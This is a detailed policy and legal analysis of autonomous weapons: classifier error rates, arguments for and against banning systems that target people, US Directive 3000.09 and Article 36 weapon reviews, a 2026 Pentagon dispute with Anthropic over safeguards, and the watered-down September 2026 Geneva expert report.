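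The law sets no percentage at which an attack becomes illegal, but Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Attacking everyone the classifier flags would plainly violate that rule in the district with 100 combatants, where a flagged person is more likely than not to be a civilian. Near a front line that nearly all civilians have left, a commander could much more easily justify using the same software. Any legal judgment of the software therefore needs to consider where it is used.

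A second check greatly improves the figures if its errors are independent of the first check's. With the same error rates, it would confirm about 90 of the 95 combatants in the first district and only one of the 99 civilians. But two programs using the same camera will often misidentify the same object, such as a spade, so a person who has watched the street for an hour would be more useful than a second program.

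Using the classifier near the front does not reduce the risk to wounded and surrendering soldiers. Suppose that a fifth of the 1,000 combatants are *hors de combat* and that the classifier, which recognises uniforms and equipment, flags them as readily as the others. It then flags 190 of them as well as the 90 civilians, so the law protects 280 of the 1,040 people flagged, or 27%. Better recognition of uniforms would make the problem worse because the classifier would flag more of the wounded, and it would improve only if the classifier could recognise surrender and injury.

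The developers could also make the classifier stricter, so that it catches, say, only 60% of combatants but wrongly flags just one civilian in 2,000. In the first district, it would then flag 60 combatants and about five civilians. To support the claim of one in 2,000 with 95% confidence, testers would need about 6,000 error-free trials, by the rule of three, on civilians who resemble those in the actual war. An infantry patrol could hardly accept missing four combatants in ten, but a force using unmanned machines might, and this is the basis of the best-known argument in favour of autonomous weapons.

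### The case that machines would kill fewer civilians

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argues that autonomous weapons should be compared with real soldiers, who are frightened, tired and sometimes vengeful. A soldier facing an unknown person may shoot at once to survive, but a robot does not have to protect itself, so its designers can program it to hold fire, move closer, and shoot only after someone has shot at it. Heyns, who called for caution about these weapons, presents this argument fairly and accepts that machines could sometimes tell fighters from civilians better than people can.

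Arkin also argues that a machine can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can, and that it feels no anger when a comrade dies. He adds that it need not ignore evidence that conflicts with its expectations, as people tend to do. That tendency may have contributed to the Patriot shootdowns, although there the false expectation came from the software. He proposed an "ethical governor", a separate part of the software that checks every planned use of force against coded legal constraints and blocks those that violate them. He did not think the machines were ready, and he supported a moratorium until they could perform at least as well as soldiers.

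If machines become better than humans at telling fighters from civilians, the law might require armies to use them. Attackers must take feasible precautions in their choice of weapons to reduce civilian harm, and some human rights groups have argued that armies should use precision bombs where they have them. The same reasoning would apply to these machines. A ban would then lead to more civilian deaths, which its supporters would have to justify.

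The United States presented a broader version of the argument in Geneva in a 2018 working paper on humanitarian benefits. The paper listed five benefits: munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves, better awareness of where civilians are, better estimates of an attack's effects, automated selection and engagement of targets, and less need to fire immediately in self-defence. It urged governments to encourage such innovation and not to stigmatise or ban it.

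Much of that list does not depend on autonomous weapons. A shell can deactivate itself after a person has chosen the target, and software can show a commander where civilians are without firing at anyone. The dispute is over automated selection and engagement. The United States argues that machines can strike more accurately, which is plausible when the target is a radar or a tank. That does not mean they can decide accurately whom to strike, because a drone can hit exactly where it aims and still have chosen the wrong person.

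Arkin's governor has a similar limitation. A rule against shooting people who are surrendering is easy to write, but the software can apply it only if another part of the system has recognised the surrender. A robot can also shoot second only if it carries a gun and survives being shot at. The Kargu-2 and the Molniya are flying bombs that destroy themselves in the attack. They could still break off when in doubt, so part of the argument still applies, but a robot that patiently approaches a suspect is unlike the weapons that armies are buying in large numbers.

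Autonomous weapons can also be compared with remote drone pilots, as well as with frightened soldiers. Like an autonomous weapon, a remote pilot is not in danger, and can wait, watch and ask a colleague. Machines would have to do better than that pilot to justify removing the pilot for humanitarian reasons. Where jamming has cut the pilot's link to the drone, though, an army may choose between an autonomous drone and artillery, and the drone could well be less harmful.

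Human Rights Watch replied differently in *Losing Humanity*, arguing that emotion causes some atrocities but prevents others, because soldiers feel compassion and sometimes refuse to fire on civilians. A machine would carry out an order to massacre a crowd if its programming allowed it. Arkin can answer that designers could forbid this in the software, but that safeguard depends on designers wanting to include it.

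### What evidence would decide it

The humanitarian argument is partly an empirical claim that a trial could test. The trial would give the same scenes to infantry soldiers, remote pilots with live video, and the machine. It would separately count the civilians and the surrendering or wounded fighters each attacked, and the combatants each missed. Missed combatants matter because a machine that never fires would attack no civilians. Actors playing the enemy should be free to try to deceive all three, and the machine's developers should not know the scenes beforehand.

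Simulated scenes reproduce fear poorly, and fear is central to Arkin's case, so field data would have to supplement the trial. For human forces, investigators can count incidents and interview the soldiers. For an autonomous weapon, they would need to know how many people it examined with its sensors and did not attack, which again depends on the army's records.

Arkin often cites a 2006 survey by an Army mental health team in which about one in ten American soldiers and marines in Iraq admitted mistreating civilians. This supports the view that human soldiers don't set a very high standard. But the mistreatment included kicking people and damaging property unnecessarily, so the survey is of little use for estimating how often soldiers shoot the wrong person by mistake.

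The battlefield cases are too poorly documented to yield an error rate for the machines. The account of Chasiv Yar gives the number of drones but not the number of people they passed over, or whether any of the dead were trying to surrender. In Zaporizhzhia the drone was searching for tanks of gas. None of these cases compares people and machines at the same task. Until armies publish a direct comparison, the claim that machines would be more humane and the claim that they never could be are both forecasts and deserve about equal weight.

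Heyns concluded in 2013 that whether autonomous weapons could comply with the law would probably depend on the situation. A system that only returns fire on a traditional battlefield might comply, he thought, while one that has to pick out plain-clothes fighters in a town might not. The base-rate example supports his conclusion. This variation makes a general rule difficult to write, which is one reason the ICRC prefers to exclude people as targets altogether.

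### The proposed ban on targeting people

In 2021, the ICRC recommended that governments prohibit autonomous weapons "designed or used to apply force against persons directly as opposed to against objects", on ethical as well as legal grounds. It proposed more detailed wording in August 2026 because the chair's draft in Geneva contained no such ban. The new paragraph would cover any autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and any whose target profile otherwise represents people. The first part closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning such mines.

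The ban would depend on what triggers the weapon, regardless of who dies. An autonomous weapon could still strike a tank with four soldiers inside, as long as its target profile described tanks. The legal reason for this seemingly arbitrary distinction is that a tank's status is much more stable than a person's. The crew can also abandon the tank, and the weapon would then not pursue them.

Some target profiles would be hard to classify as representing either objects or people. A motorcycle is an object, but a weapon programmed to attack moving motorcycles is in practice a weapon for killing riders. The same is true of a profile for rifles, since a moving rifle is usually being carried by someone. The phrase about profiles that "otherwise" represent people could cover both cases if negotiators made that clear.

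The ICRC says it struggles to imagine realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. Even in a front-line trench that civilians left months ago, where there is almost no risk to them (bottom row of the table), the weapon may face soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The ICRC explicitly mentions both groups, along with the prohibition on giving "no quarter", which means fighting so as to leave no survivors. A weapon that cannot recognise surrender comes close to doing that in practice, even if nobody ordered it. This is the ICRC's strongest legal point because it holds even in the setting most favourable to the weapon.

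This argument doesn't quite prove that every use of these drones would be unlawful. The law allows soldiers to fire artillery into a trench where some of the men may be wounded, if they are attacking the position and the remaining fighters. Defenders of autonomous weapons can argue that a drone is no worse, but a drone selects individual targets, so it may attack a wounded man because he matches its target profile.

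The ICRC also worries that, after a war, armed groups could acquire or modify such weapons and police could use them, although human rights law allows lethal force only as a last resort, when absolutely necessary. Much of Human Rights Watch's 2025 report, *A Hazard to Human Rights*, covers dangers of this kind, including the threat to peaceful assembly. Unlike limits on battlefield use, a ban on manufacture and transfer would help here, but the cheap computer from Zaporizhzhia suggests that a determined group would need little to build its own weapons.

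Most governments that want a treaty have called for prohibitions on systems that by nature lack meaningful human control or that target people, according to *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. However, advocates did not make a ban on targeting people a condition for starting talks. Human Rights Watch (2026) told delegates in September that the prohibitions should extend to weapons that target people, but that this change could wait for negotiations. This was probably sensible, since insisting on the ban could have lost them the rest of the text. But it also left the rule that matters most to many campaigners until the stage when military powers would resist hardest.

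### An objection that accuracy cannot answer

Even if the trials showed that the machine attacked fewer civilians than soldiers did and recognised every surrender, many people would still object to it. Heyns explains this objection by asking whether it is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, "no matter the level of technical competence at which they operate". If it is, he writes, no other consideration, including lives saved, can justify using them.

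The argument from dignity is roughly that killing is so serious that a human must first consider whether this particular person should die. A human making that decision can grasp what a death means and must live with having caused it. Software that matches a body to a target profile does neither, so it treats the person as an object to be sorted. The philosopher Peter Asaro concludes from this that humanitarian law implicitly requires a human decision to kill, and that every death without one is arbitrary. The argument applies to enemy soldiers as much as to civilians. In July 2026 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, likewise called machines that take life without human control "morally repugnant".

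A requirement that humans decide about each person they kill is hard to apply to weapons that armies already use. A gunner who shells a trench or a pilot who bombs a barracks does not consider each soldier inside. Rešlová asks law students whether humans must decide to kill a particular person or only a certain number of people. Much of modern warfare would fail the first standard, but a commander who sends an autonomous weapon against a known enemy unit may meet the second.

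Supporters can answer that the gunner decides to attack those people, there and then, while the commander of an autonomous weapon authorises deaths that may occur hours later, without knowing who will die. The difference is real but one of degree, and it shrinks if the weapon searches one trench for five minutes. Heyns also concedes that human deliberation is not always feasible in war. A soldier firing at a muzzle flash, for example, does not reflect on the life of the person behind it.

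The more painful objection is that if an autonomous weapon killed ten civilians where soldiers would have killed twenty, a ban on grounds of dignity would mean ten more deaths. Those ten people would presumably rather live than have a human decide to attack them. A defender of the dignity argument can reply that some acts are wrong even when they reduce the number of deaths, and that the law already forbids some of them, such as executing prisoners to shorten a war. But the prisoner is the person wronged by the execution, whereas the extra people killed under a ban would be civilians, whom the ban was partly meant to honour. People who judge acts by their results will probably never accept the dignity argument.

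## National checks before a weapon is fielded

The United States and Russia oppose a treaty on autonomous weapons partly because they think existing law is enough. On this view, a state that properly tests a weapon and checks its legality before fielding it will reject one that cannot tell a bus from a troop carrier, so negotiators in Geneva don't need to write a special rule against such weapons. The strength of this argument depends on the checks. The best documented ones are American, and they were disputed in Washington for much of 2026.

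### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I of 1977, from which the British campaign group takes its name, obliges each party to determine whether using a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The duty starts when a state studies or develops a weapon. It also applies when a state acquires or adopts one, so an army that buys a finished drone abroad has to review it too.

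A reviewer usually begins with any treaty the state has joined that bans the particular weapon, such as the protocol on blinding lasers. The reviewer then applies the general rules, which forbid weapons that are indiscriminate by nature or that cause unnecessary suffering. The reviewer can approve the weapon, reject it, or approve it only for certain uses. The review of a rifle leaves distinction, proportionality and precautions to the soldier who fires it. An autonomous weapon does part of the soldier's job in software, so the reviewer also has to judge how well the software does it, which few lawyers can do without engineers.

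The protocol has more than 170 parties, but researchers have identified only about 20 states with a regular review procedure. Others may review weapons without saying so. Article 36 lets each state decide who does the review and what tests it requires, and no state has to publish the result.

The article also does not bind the United States, which signed the protocol but never ratified it, or Turkey, which never joined and which produces the Kargu-2. The United States has still reviewed its weapons since the 1970s as a matter of policy. Some lawyers argue that every state must review its weapons, because it cannot obey the ban on indiscriminate weapons without finding out which weapons are indiscriminate. That argument is reasonable, but it gives other countries little basis for asking to see a state's review.

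### How the American directive works

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The revised text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect in January 2023. Breaking Defense reported that the revision added a flowchart and a working group to advise on reviews, but no major new limits. As Lawfare explains, the directive only determines which weapons need extra scrutiny. Many people, including some in the Pentagon, mistakenly believe that it bans certain weapons.

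The directive requires designers to build each weapon so that its users can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force, but it does not define "appropriate". American diplomats said in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level depends on where an army uses the weapon, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The reasoning has some merit, since a ship under missile attack and a drone searching for vehicles need different kinds of supervision. But people can exercise all of that judgment before launch. A commander who has studied the area and chosen a type of target may have satisfied the requirement even if nobody sees the object that the weapon strikes.

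The testing rules are more specific and require "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for further input. Testers must also look for "unanticipated emergent behavior". This is a demanding standard, but a few hundred trials without a failure can support only a modest claim about the weapon's failure rate.

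Some weapons then need two approvals, each from three senior officials. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff examine the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research, and the officials review the test results. By that stage, the legal review must be complete and there must be a way to monitor the weapon in service. The deputy secretary can waive the process in "cases of urgent military need". Congress has since enacted a provision on the notification of such waivers (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*).

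The directive exempts four groups of weapons from senior approval, though not from testing or legal review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected;
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, by attacking objects during sudden or massed attacks;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels by attacking objects;
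- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as electronic jamming.

A Patriot in automatic mode, guarding a base against missiles, seems to fit the second exemption. Patriots in this sort of role shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The exemption rests on the assumption that a supervisor and a narrow defensive task make a weapon safe enough, but in 2003 they did not. Senior approval might not have helped either, because three busy officials would probably have overlooked that the criteria for recognising a missile were too broad, a flaw that more realistic tests could have exposed.

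The semi-autonomous category is also not sharply defined. Just Security complains that the Pentagon has not said how tightly an operator must define a target group. This is a little unfair, since the directive's glossary counts a particular formation of tanks as a specific group, but not a type of target such as a model of tank. The article's stronger example is an operator who sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives, it is unclear whether the drones may search for them one by one, or whether doing so would make the swarm an autonomous weapon.

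The directive defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law and the commander's intent allow. It lists coding errors, decoys, jamming, operators' mistakes and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the possible causes of failure, so the policy covers surprises as well as malfunctions. Designers must reduce the risk to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The directive adds that this does not mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never attacking anything. That is reasonable, but the directive does not specify an acceptable level. It makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds.

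### The rewrite and the dispute with Anthropic

The 2023 version of the directive was still the latest in March 2026, when the Congressional Research Service described it. On 5 June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. Just Security still called the update pending in late July, and the Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Trump's AI mandate* treated it as forthcoming in the last week of the period. Any later version could change the exemptions, approvals or tests.

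The memorandum calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, but also for AI to be reliable and controllable. Shanahan, a veteran of Pentagon policymaking, told Breaking Defense that 90 days was tight but feasible if the changes were modest. Senator Ruben Gallego was more worried. In a letter to the Pentagon, he asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, and warned that an adversary might provoke accidents with hastily fielded weapons so that allies would withdraw access to their bases or airspace (Gallego, 2026). The 2003 shootdown of a British aircraft over Kuwait is a reason to take the first concern seriously. The second is more speculative, but an adversary could try it cheaply by spoofing a sensor.

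By then the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, had already clashed with a supplier over autonomous weapons. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that on 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. The AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company. According to Hoodline (2026), the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and a judge temporarily blocked the designation.

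The June memorandum went further, telling agencies to make sure that no company could disable an AI system the armed forces depend on or prevent its use, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' website, observers largely see the clause on ending contracts as a response to the Anthropic dispute.

The government fairly objected that voters cannot remove a software supplier, and that few armies would accept one that could switch off a system in the middle of a war. But "any lawful use" protects people only if someone has established that the use is lawful, which for an autonomous weapon means the legal review. Anthropic's condition was stricter than the directive, which lets officials approve a fully autonomous weapon. Without such conditions, only the department's own checks remain before a weapon reaches a commander,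 and the supplier may know more than the reviewers about how its model fails.

### One drone, from design to update

A hypothetical example shows how often a weapon may need a new review. An American army unit wants a loitering munition to destroy mobile rocket launchers in a desert. In the first version, an operator selects each launcher on a screen. Developers later add a mode in which the drone searches 25 square kilometres for up to 30 minutes and selects the launchers itself. The table applies to this example the January 2023 directive and the ICRC's view that a change in how a weapon selects or engages targets calls for a new legal review.

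| What happens | New legal review? | New senior approval? |
|---|---|---|
| The army designs the version with an operator picking targets | Yes | No, because it is semi-autonomous |
| Developers add the search mode | Yes | Yes, before development and again before fielding |
| An update corrects the battery display | Probably not | No, but testers check that safety features still work |
| The enemy disguises launchers as lorries, and developers retrain the recognition software | Yes | Yes, if the drone now differs substantially from the approved one |
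| The army sends the same drone to a port city | Yes, if the first review assumed a desert | Yes, if the approval covered only deserts |
| Commanders add fuel lorries to the targets | Yes | Yes |
| Twelve drones start to share what they detect | Yes | Probably, because the software works differently |
| The drone starts to learn during its flights | Yes, but no fixed version exists to review | Yes, with the same difficulty |

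Retraining is the most awkward entry, because the drone looks the same afterwards and may have the same name and warhead. Software retrained to recognise launchers under tarpaulins may also begin to flag ordinary lorries under tarpaulins, which the old version ignored. The directive's working group gives advice when a military service asks for it, so the service that wants the update seems to be the first to decide whether this is a substantial difference.

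Small updates can also add up to a weapon that is very different from the one officials approved, even if each update changes little. The directive addresses this sensibly, at least on paper, by comparing a modified weapon with the approved one, but this works only if the service keeps testing against the original.

Frequent software updates make review harder. If developers retrain the software every two weeks and a full review takes 12 weeks, six newer versions will exist by the time the reviewers finish. The army must then choose between a reviewed version that the enemy has learned to fool and a newer one that nobody has reviewed. The directive adds to the pressure for fast updates because, with good reason, it requires developers to demonstrate before fielding that they can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

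Reviewers could partly solve this problem by reviewing the method of updating in advance. They could approve any retrained version that passed a fixed set of trials, including a limit on how many civilian lorries it flagged, and require a new review for any version that failed. Routine updates could then go out within days. But the trials would include only the disguises that testers had thought of, and testers would have to revise them whenever the enemy changed tactics. This approach would not work for a drone that learns in flight, because reviewers would have to approve every version it might become.

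If the drone is moved to the port city, its software stays the same, but there may be a hundred times as many civilian lorries around it. No reviewer can list every place an army might send a weapon over 20 years, and lawyers generally read Article 36 as requiring a judgment about the weapon's normal or expected use. A careful reviewer would therefore approve the drone for deserts only. Under the directive, commanders must use a weapon in line with its testing and approval, so this condition would bind them if they were told of it and did not get a waiver.

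A similar question arises when an army changes how much it lets a drone do. Anduril, an American weapons company, markets its Altius drones as able to carry out a whole mission under an operator's supervision. According to Just Security, its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still had to approve each attack. If an army dropped that step, the drone would become an autonomous weapon with no change to its hardware. The directive requires approval for such a change, but outsiders would have as much trouble noticing it as the UN panel had with the Kargu-2 in Libya.

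When the 12 drones start sharing what they detect, the weapon is no longer a single object. Suppose a program on a server collects the reports, ranks the likely launchers and sends a drone to each. The server carries no warhead, so the directive, which covers only weapon systems, may not apply to it. If reviewers examined every drone but not the ranking program, they could miss a bad ranking. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon system in its own right. That is probably the right approach, though it would mean more work. A network of five programs, each updated four times a year, would change 20 times a year, and any of those changes could affect how the other programs behave.

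### Whether reviews are enough

Supporters of national reviews can point to advantages over a treaty. Reviewers can read secret test results, attach conditions to a single weapon and reassess it after an update, whereas amending a CCW protocol takes consensus. They also do not need a definition that suits every country. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* argues that even the Pentagon's definitions are too imprecise, because many existing weapons fit more than one of them depending on their mode. Reviewers can largely avoid that dispute because they are assessing one weapon and its settings.

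It is much harder to show that reviews already keep out unlawful weapons. In March 2019, more than six years after the first version of Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through senior review, according to DefenseScoop (2023). The armed forces may have avoided building anything that needed it, or the exemptions may have covered everything they built. Either way, the approval process had not yet been tried on a real weapon. An official said in August 2023 that the process had started but that the details were classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers have rejected anything.

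It is unclear whether the checks will keep up with the number of weapons. The administration's 2026 budget request would cut the Pentagon's operational testing office by two-thirds, Liang reports. The department is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to build cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a 30 November memo gives the command until 1 October 2027 to reach initial capability. Reviewers with less test data and more weapons to assess would have to rely more on what manufacturers tell them.

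Human Rights Watch (2023) called for transparent reviews and few waivers, and pointed out that the directive does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones. It also wants a treaty, and the history of blinding lasers is a good reason for one. The Pentagon's lawyers and Sweden read much the same general rules differently, and it took the protocol to settle whether those lasers were legal. More tests or a more careful review would not have settled the question.

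National policy is also easy to change, which helps when a rule turns out to be wrong. But a single presidential memorandum ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09 in 90 days, and a rival government has little reason to limit its own weapons in return for a policy that the Pentagon could revise that quickly. The United States likewise has little reason to trust a Russian review that it will never see.

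National reviews cannot replace shared international limits, although the limits would not work without them. If a treaty banned autonomous weapons that target people, each defence ministry would still have to examine the software to find out what its target profiles describe. Opponents of a treaty are right that this work would probably prevent more accidents than a general clause about human control. But it would do so only in countries that did it honestly, and a treaty could at least oblige other countries to start reviewing their weapons.

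Congress has considered making the American reviews easier to check. A bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved on 10 June would write the review process into law, require records of how a weapon selected its targets, and set up a database of failures and near misses. It would also make the Pentagon report incidents and share details of its safety tests with Congress, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The House version left more to the Pentagon, and Liang thought the Senate text's prospects were uncertain. Even if it passed, foreign governments would learn little from reports to Congress. Any government could tell them more by publishing how many autonomous weapons it reviewed, restricted and rejected each year, without naming the weapons.

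## The text agreed in Geneva in September 2026

On 4 September 2026 the Group of Experts adopted a report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) containing elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons. Any party to the CCW could have blocked it and none did, so the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have all accepted a shared description of these weapons and some statements about how people should control them. The report is not legally binding, and it is weaker than the draft delegates were discussing two days earlier. Much of what they cut concerned whether people can foresee what a weapon will do.

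Delegates agreed the text after its official date. On the Friday evening the chair, Robert in den Bosch, suggested that they "stop the clock", a device that lets a meeting run past its deadline without formally doing so. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), they finished early on Saturday morning with a "significantly watered down" report.

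### From the guiding principles to the rolling text

In 2019 the CCW's parties endorsed 11 guiding principles that the Group of Experts had drafted. Among other things, the principles affirm that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, that people cannot transfer accountability to machines, and that states must check whether a new weapon is lawful. They are so general that a government could accept all 11 without changing anything it was building.

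The Group of Experts' 2023 report was more practical. It ruled out the use of autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and listed some ways to stay within the law, such as limiting a weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its operation.

In den Bosch introduced the rolling text in 2024 as a synthesis of governments' proposals. Delegates argued in detail over its sections, known as boxes. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) recounts a week in September 2025 when they discussed a new version of the first box on the Thursday and further wording from the Red Cross on the Friday.

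The version of 18 December 2025 is the most useful baseline for judging the final report. The GGE on LAWS draft records at the start that delegates had "provisionally found consensus" on its wording, on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Any delegation could therefore reopen any clause until the end. The chair issued another version on 5 June 2026, a draft report on 7 July and a revised draft on 3 September, the day before the deadline, according to the document list of the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026).

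### December and September compared

A week after the adoption, at a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference, many governments described what the report contained and had lost. The United Nations transcripts of that meeting and of the final week of talks are automatic, with obvious errors such as "laws" for LAWS, so the gist of a statement is more reliable than its exact words. The table compares the December draft with the adopted report, relying largely on delegates' descriptions.

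| Subject | Draft of 18 December 2025 | Report of 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A "functionally integrated combination" that can identify, select and engage a target | Weapons and components "operating together" that are capable of doing so with loss of life |
| Effects that people cannot anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | No such ban |
| Making or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law | States "shall refrain" | No such clause |
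| Human role | "Human judgement and control" needed | "Control and human judgment" needed |
| Limits on targets, duration, area and number of attacks | States should set them | No delegation listed them as lost |
| Changes to mission parameters | The system should make no significant change without human intervention | No such clause |
| Deactivation | People should be able to switch the weapon off in time, or it should disable itself | No delegation listed it as lost |
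| Legal review | States should review new weapons and significant modifications | Nothing on modifications |
| Testing | Should include realistic simulations | Less detail on how to test |
| Bias | States should reduce bias in data and in operators | Kept, though Mexico wanted firmer wording |
| Accountability | Stays with people, and states must investigate incidents | Principle kept, with less on how to apply it |
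| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | No such clause |

The agreed text probably kept the limits on targets, time and area in some form. The chair presented the revised draft on 3 September and said that one of the measures for human control, apparently the one containing these limits, essentially followed the 2023 report. This evidence is indirect. Norway complained afterwards that the report lists only some of the measures needed to keep control.

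In the December wording, "human" came first and described both control and judgement. After the adoption, the United States, Brazil, Norway and the ICRC all referred to "control and human judgment", in which "human" describes only the judgement. A government could therefore more easily argue that software may exercise some of the control. Italy told the United Nations meeting that people may exercise control and judgement "directly or indirectly", which would presumably cover limits that a programmer sets before launch. Indirect control is sensible for a ship's gun that has seconds to react, but for a drone that searches a district for an hour, it could mean that nobody makes any judgement after takeoff.

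Another change concerned how well people must understand a weapon. The December draft asked states to ensure that commanders and operators understood a weapon's capabilities, limits and expected effects. On 3 September the chair changed this to a requirement that they *can* understand these things, because understanding itself is difficult to guarantee. That reason is sound, but a state would meet the new requirement by providing a manual even if nobody in the unit had read it.

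### What delegates cut, and when

The chair first removed the clause on making and transferring weapons, and did so openly. The December version obliged states not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer any autonomous weapon that could not comply with humanitarian law, except for small numbers kept for training and for developing countermeasures. Some delegations refused to accept "shall" because it is treaty language. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) for 3 September, the chair thought "should" was no better, because it might weaken duties that states already have. If a treaty already forbids a country to transfer a certain weapon, a text under which it merely "should" not do so is weaker than the existing ban. He left the matter to future negotiators.

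Some states also had doubts about the substance of the clause. In the United Nations session of 2 September, Ukraine asked whether it was meant to be as absolute as the bans on weapons of mass destruction. Australia could accept it on the understanding that later negotiations would work out the exceptions. After the clause was dropped, Austria, Brazil and Belgium expressed regret, and Armenia said it would have liked the text to address the risk that transferred weapons end up in the wrong hands. On transfers, the September report is weaker than the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which forbids transfers to anyone.

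The agreed text leaves out the words "predictable", "reliable", "explainable" and "traceable". Brazil told the United Nations preparatory meeting that all earlier versions of the rolling text had referred to reliability, predictability and traceability. The December version contains none of these words, although it asks for effects that people can "adequately" anticipate. According to Ireland, all three were in the version of 5 June. The omission therefore changed little compared with December, but it was a clear retreat from the summer's drafts.

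Most of the objections that delegates raised at the United Nations session on 2 September were about wording. Britain pointed out that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning, and wanted to put "sufficiently" before "predictable". Australia and Singapore wanted a similar qualifier, and Singapore noted that the United Arab Emirates and others kept asking how much predictability the text would require. Britain also argued that engineers use "traceable" to mean that one can reconstruct how a system reached its output, not that one can find the person responsible, so "explainable" would be enough. These points were reasonable, and a qualifier would have answered most of them. The next day, the chair kept the disputed terms in his revised draft and added an explanation of what they required, although he acknowledged that some delegations did not regard them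 as agreed terms of humanitarian law.

A speaker for Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security had argued that the substance of the four words mattered more than the labels, and that most of it was already elsewhere in the draft. The speaker said that testing and the rules on bias covered reliability, the requirement to understand the weapon covered explainability, and the ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate covered predictability. Traceability had the weakest coverage, so the speaker proposed that states keep records, such as operational logs, that would let them later review how a weapon had functioned. Such a log would have helped the UN panel in Libya if its investigators could have seen it.

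This was good advice for the draft as it stood that day. But delegates then dropped the ban as well as the words.

The bigger loss is the December draft's ban on using an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack could not be "anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. The ban was still in the text on 2 September, when Panama defended it as a restatement of the existing rules on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. The chair did not mention removing it when he presented his revised draft on Thursday morning, so it was probably removed in the last day and a half of the talks. Brazil and the ICRC told the United Nations preparatory meeting that the ban was missing, and the ICRC added that it had had broad support throughout the talks.

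Nobody seems to have explained in those public sessions why the clause had to be removed, but a legal objection is easy to construct. Additional Protocol I forbids attacks whose effects people cannot *limit* as the law requires. That rule does not mention *anticipating* the effects, so a government could argue that the clause presented a new requirement as an old one. The United States had raised a similar concern in the United Nations session on Thursday, when it insisted that the text should state legal principles accurately and clearly mark anything that was not one. A strong counterargument is that nobody can limit effects they do not foresee, and the ICRC uses roughly this reasoning to get from the existing law to its proposed ban. But this is still an interpretation of the law, and the clause was meant to settle it.

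A restriction on weapons that change their own instructions stayed in the text longer. Under the December draft, states should ensure that a system could not significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during an operation. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey was still referring to this clause on Friday afternoon, in a statement it had prepared for the adoption. Turkey wanted to record that a weapon could still act autonomously within parameters a human had authorised, for example to navigate or protect itself. Norway and France later listed the restriction among the report's omissions, so delegates must have removed it on that last day.

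They also cut the measure on reviewing a weapon again after a modification. Some delegations had considered it a duplicate of the general measure on legal reviews. Ukraine replied, surely correctly, that the general measure covered new weapons and this one covered changes to existing weapons. Britain supported the measure but preferred that a "material" impact trigger the review, a standard more familiar to military lawyers. After the adoption, the United States said that the group had needed more time to decide when and how states should review modifications. That question is hard, as the example of the drone with retrained recognition software showed, but without the measure each government will decide for itself.

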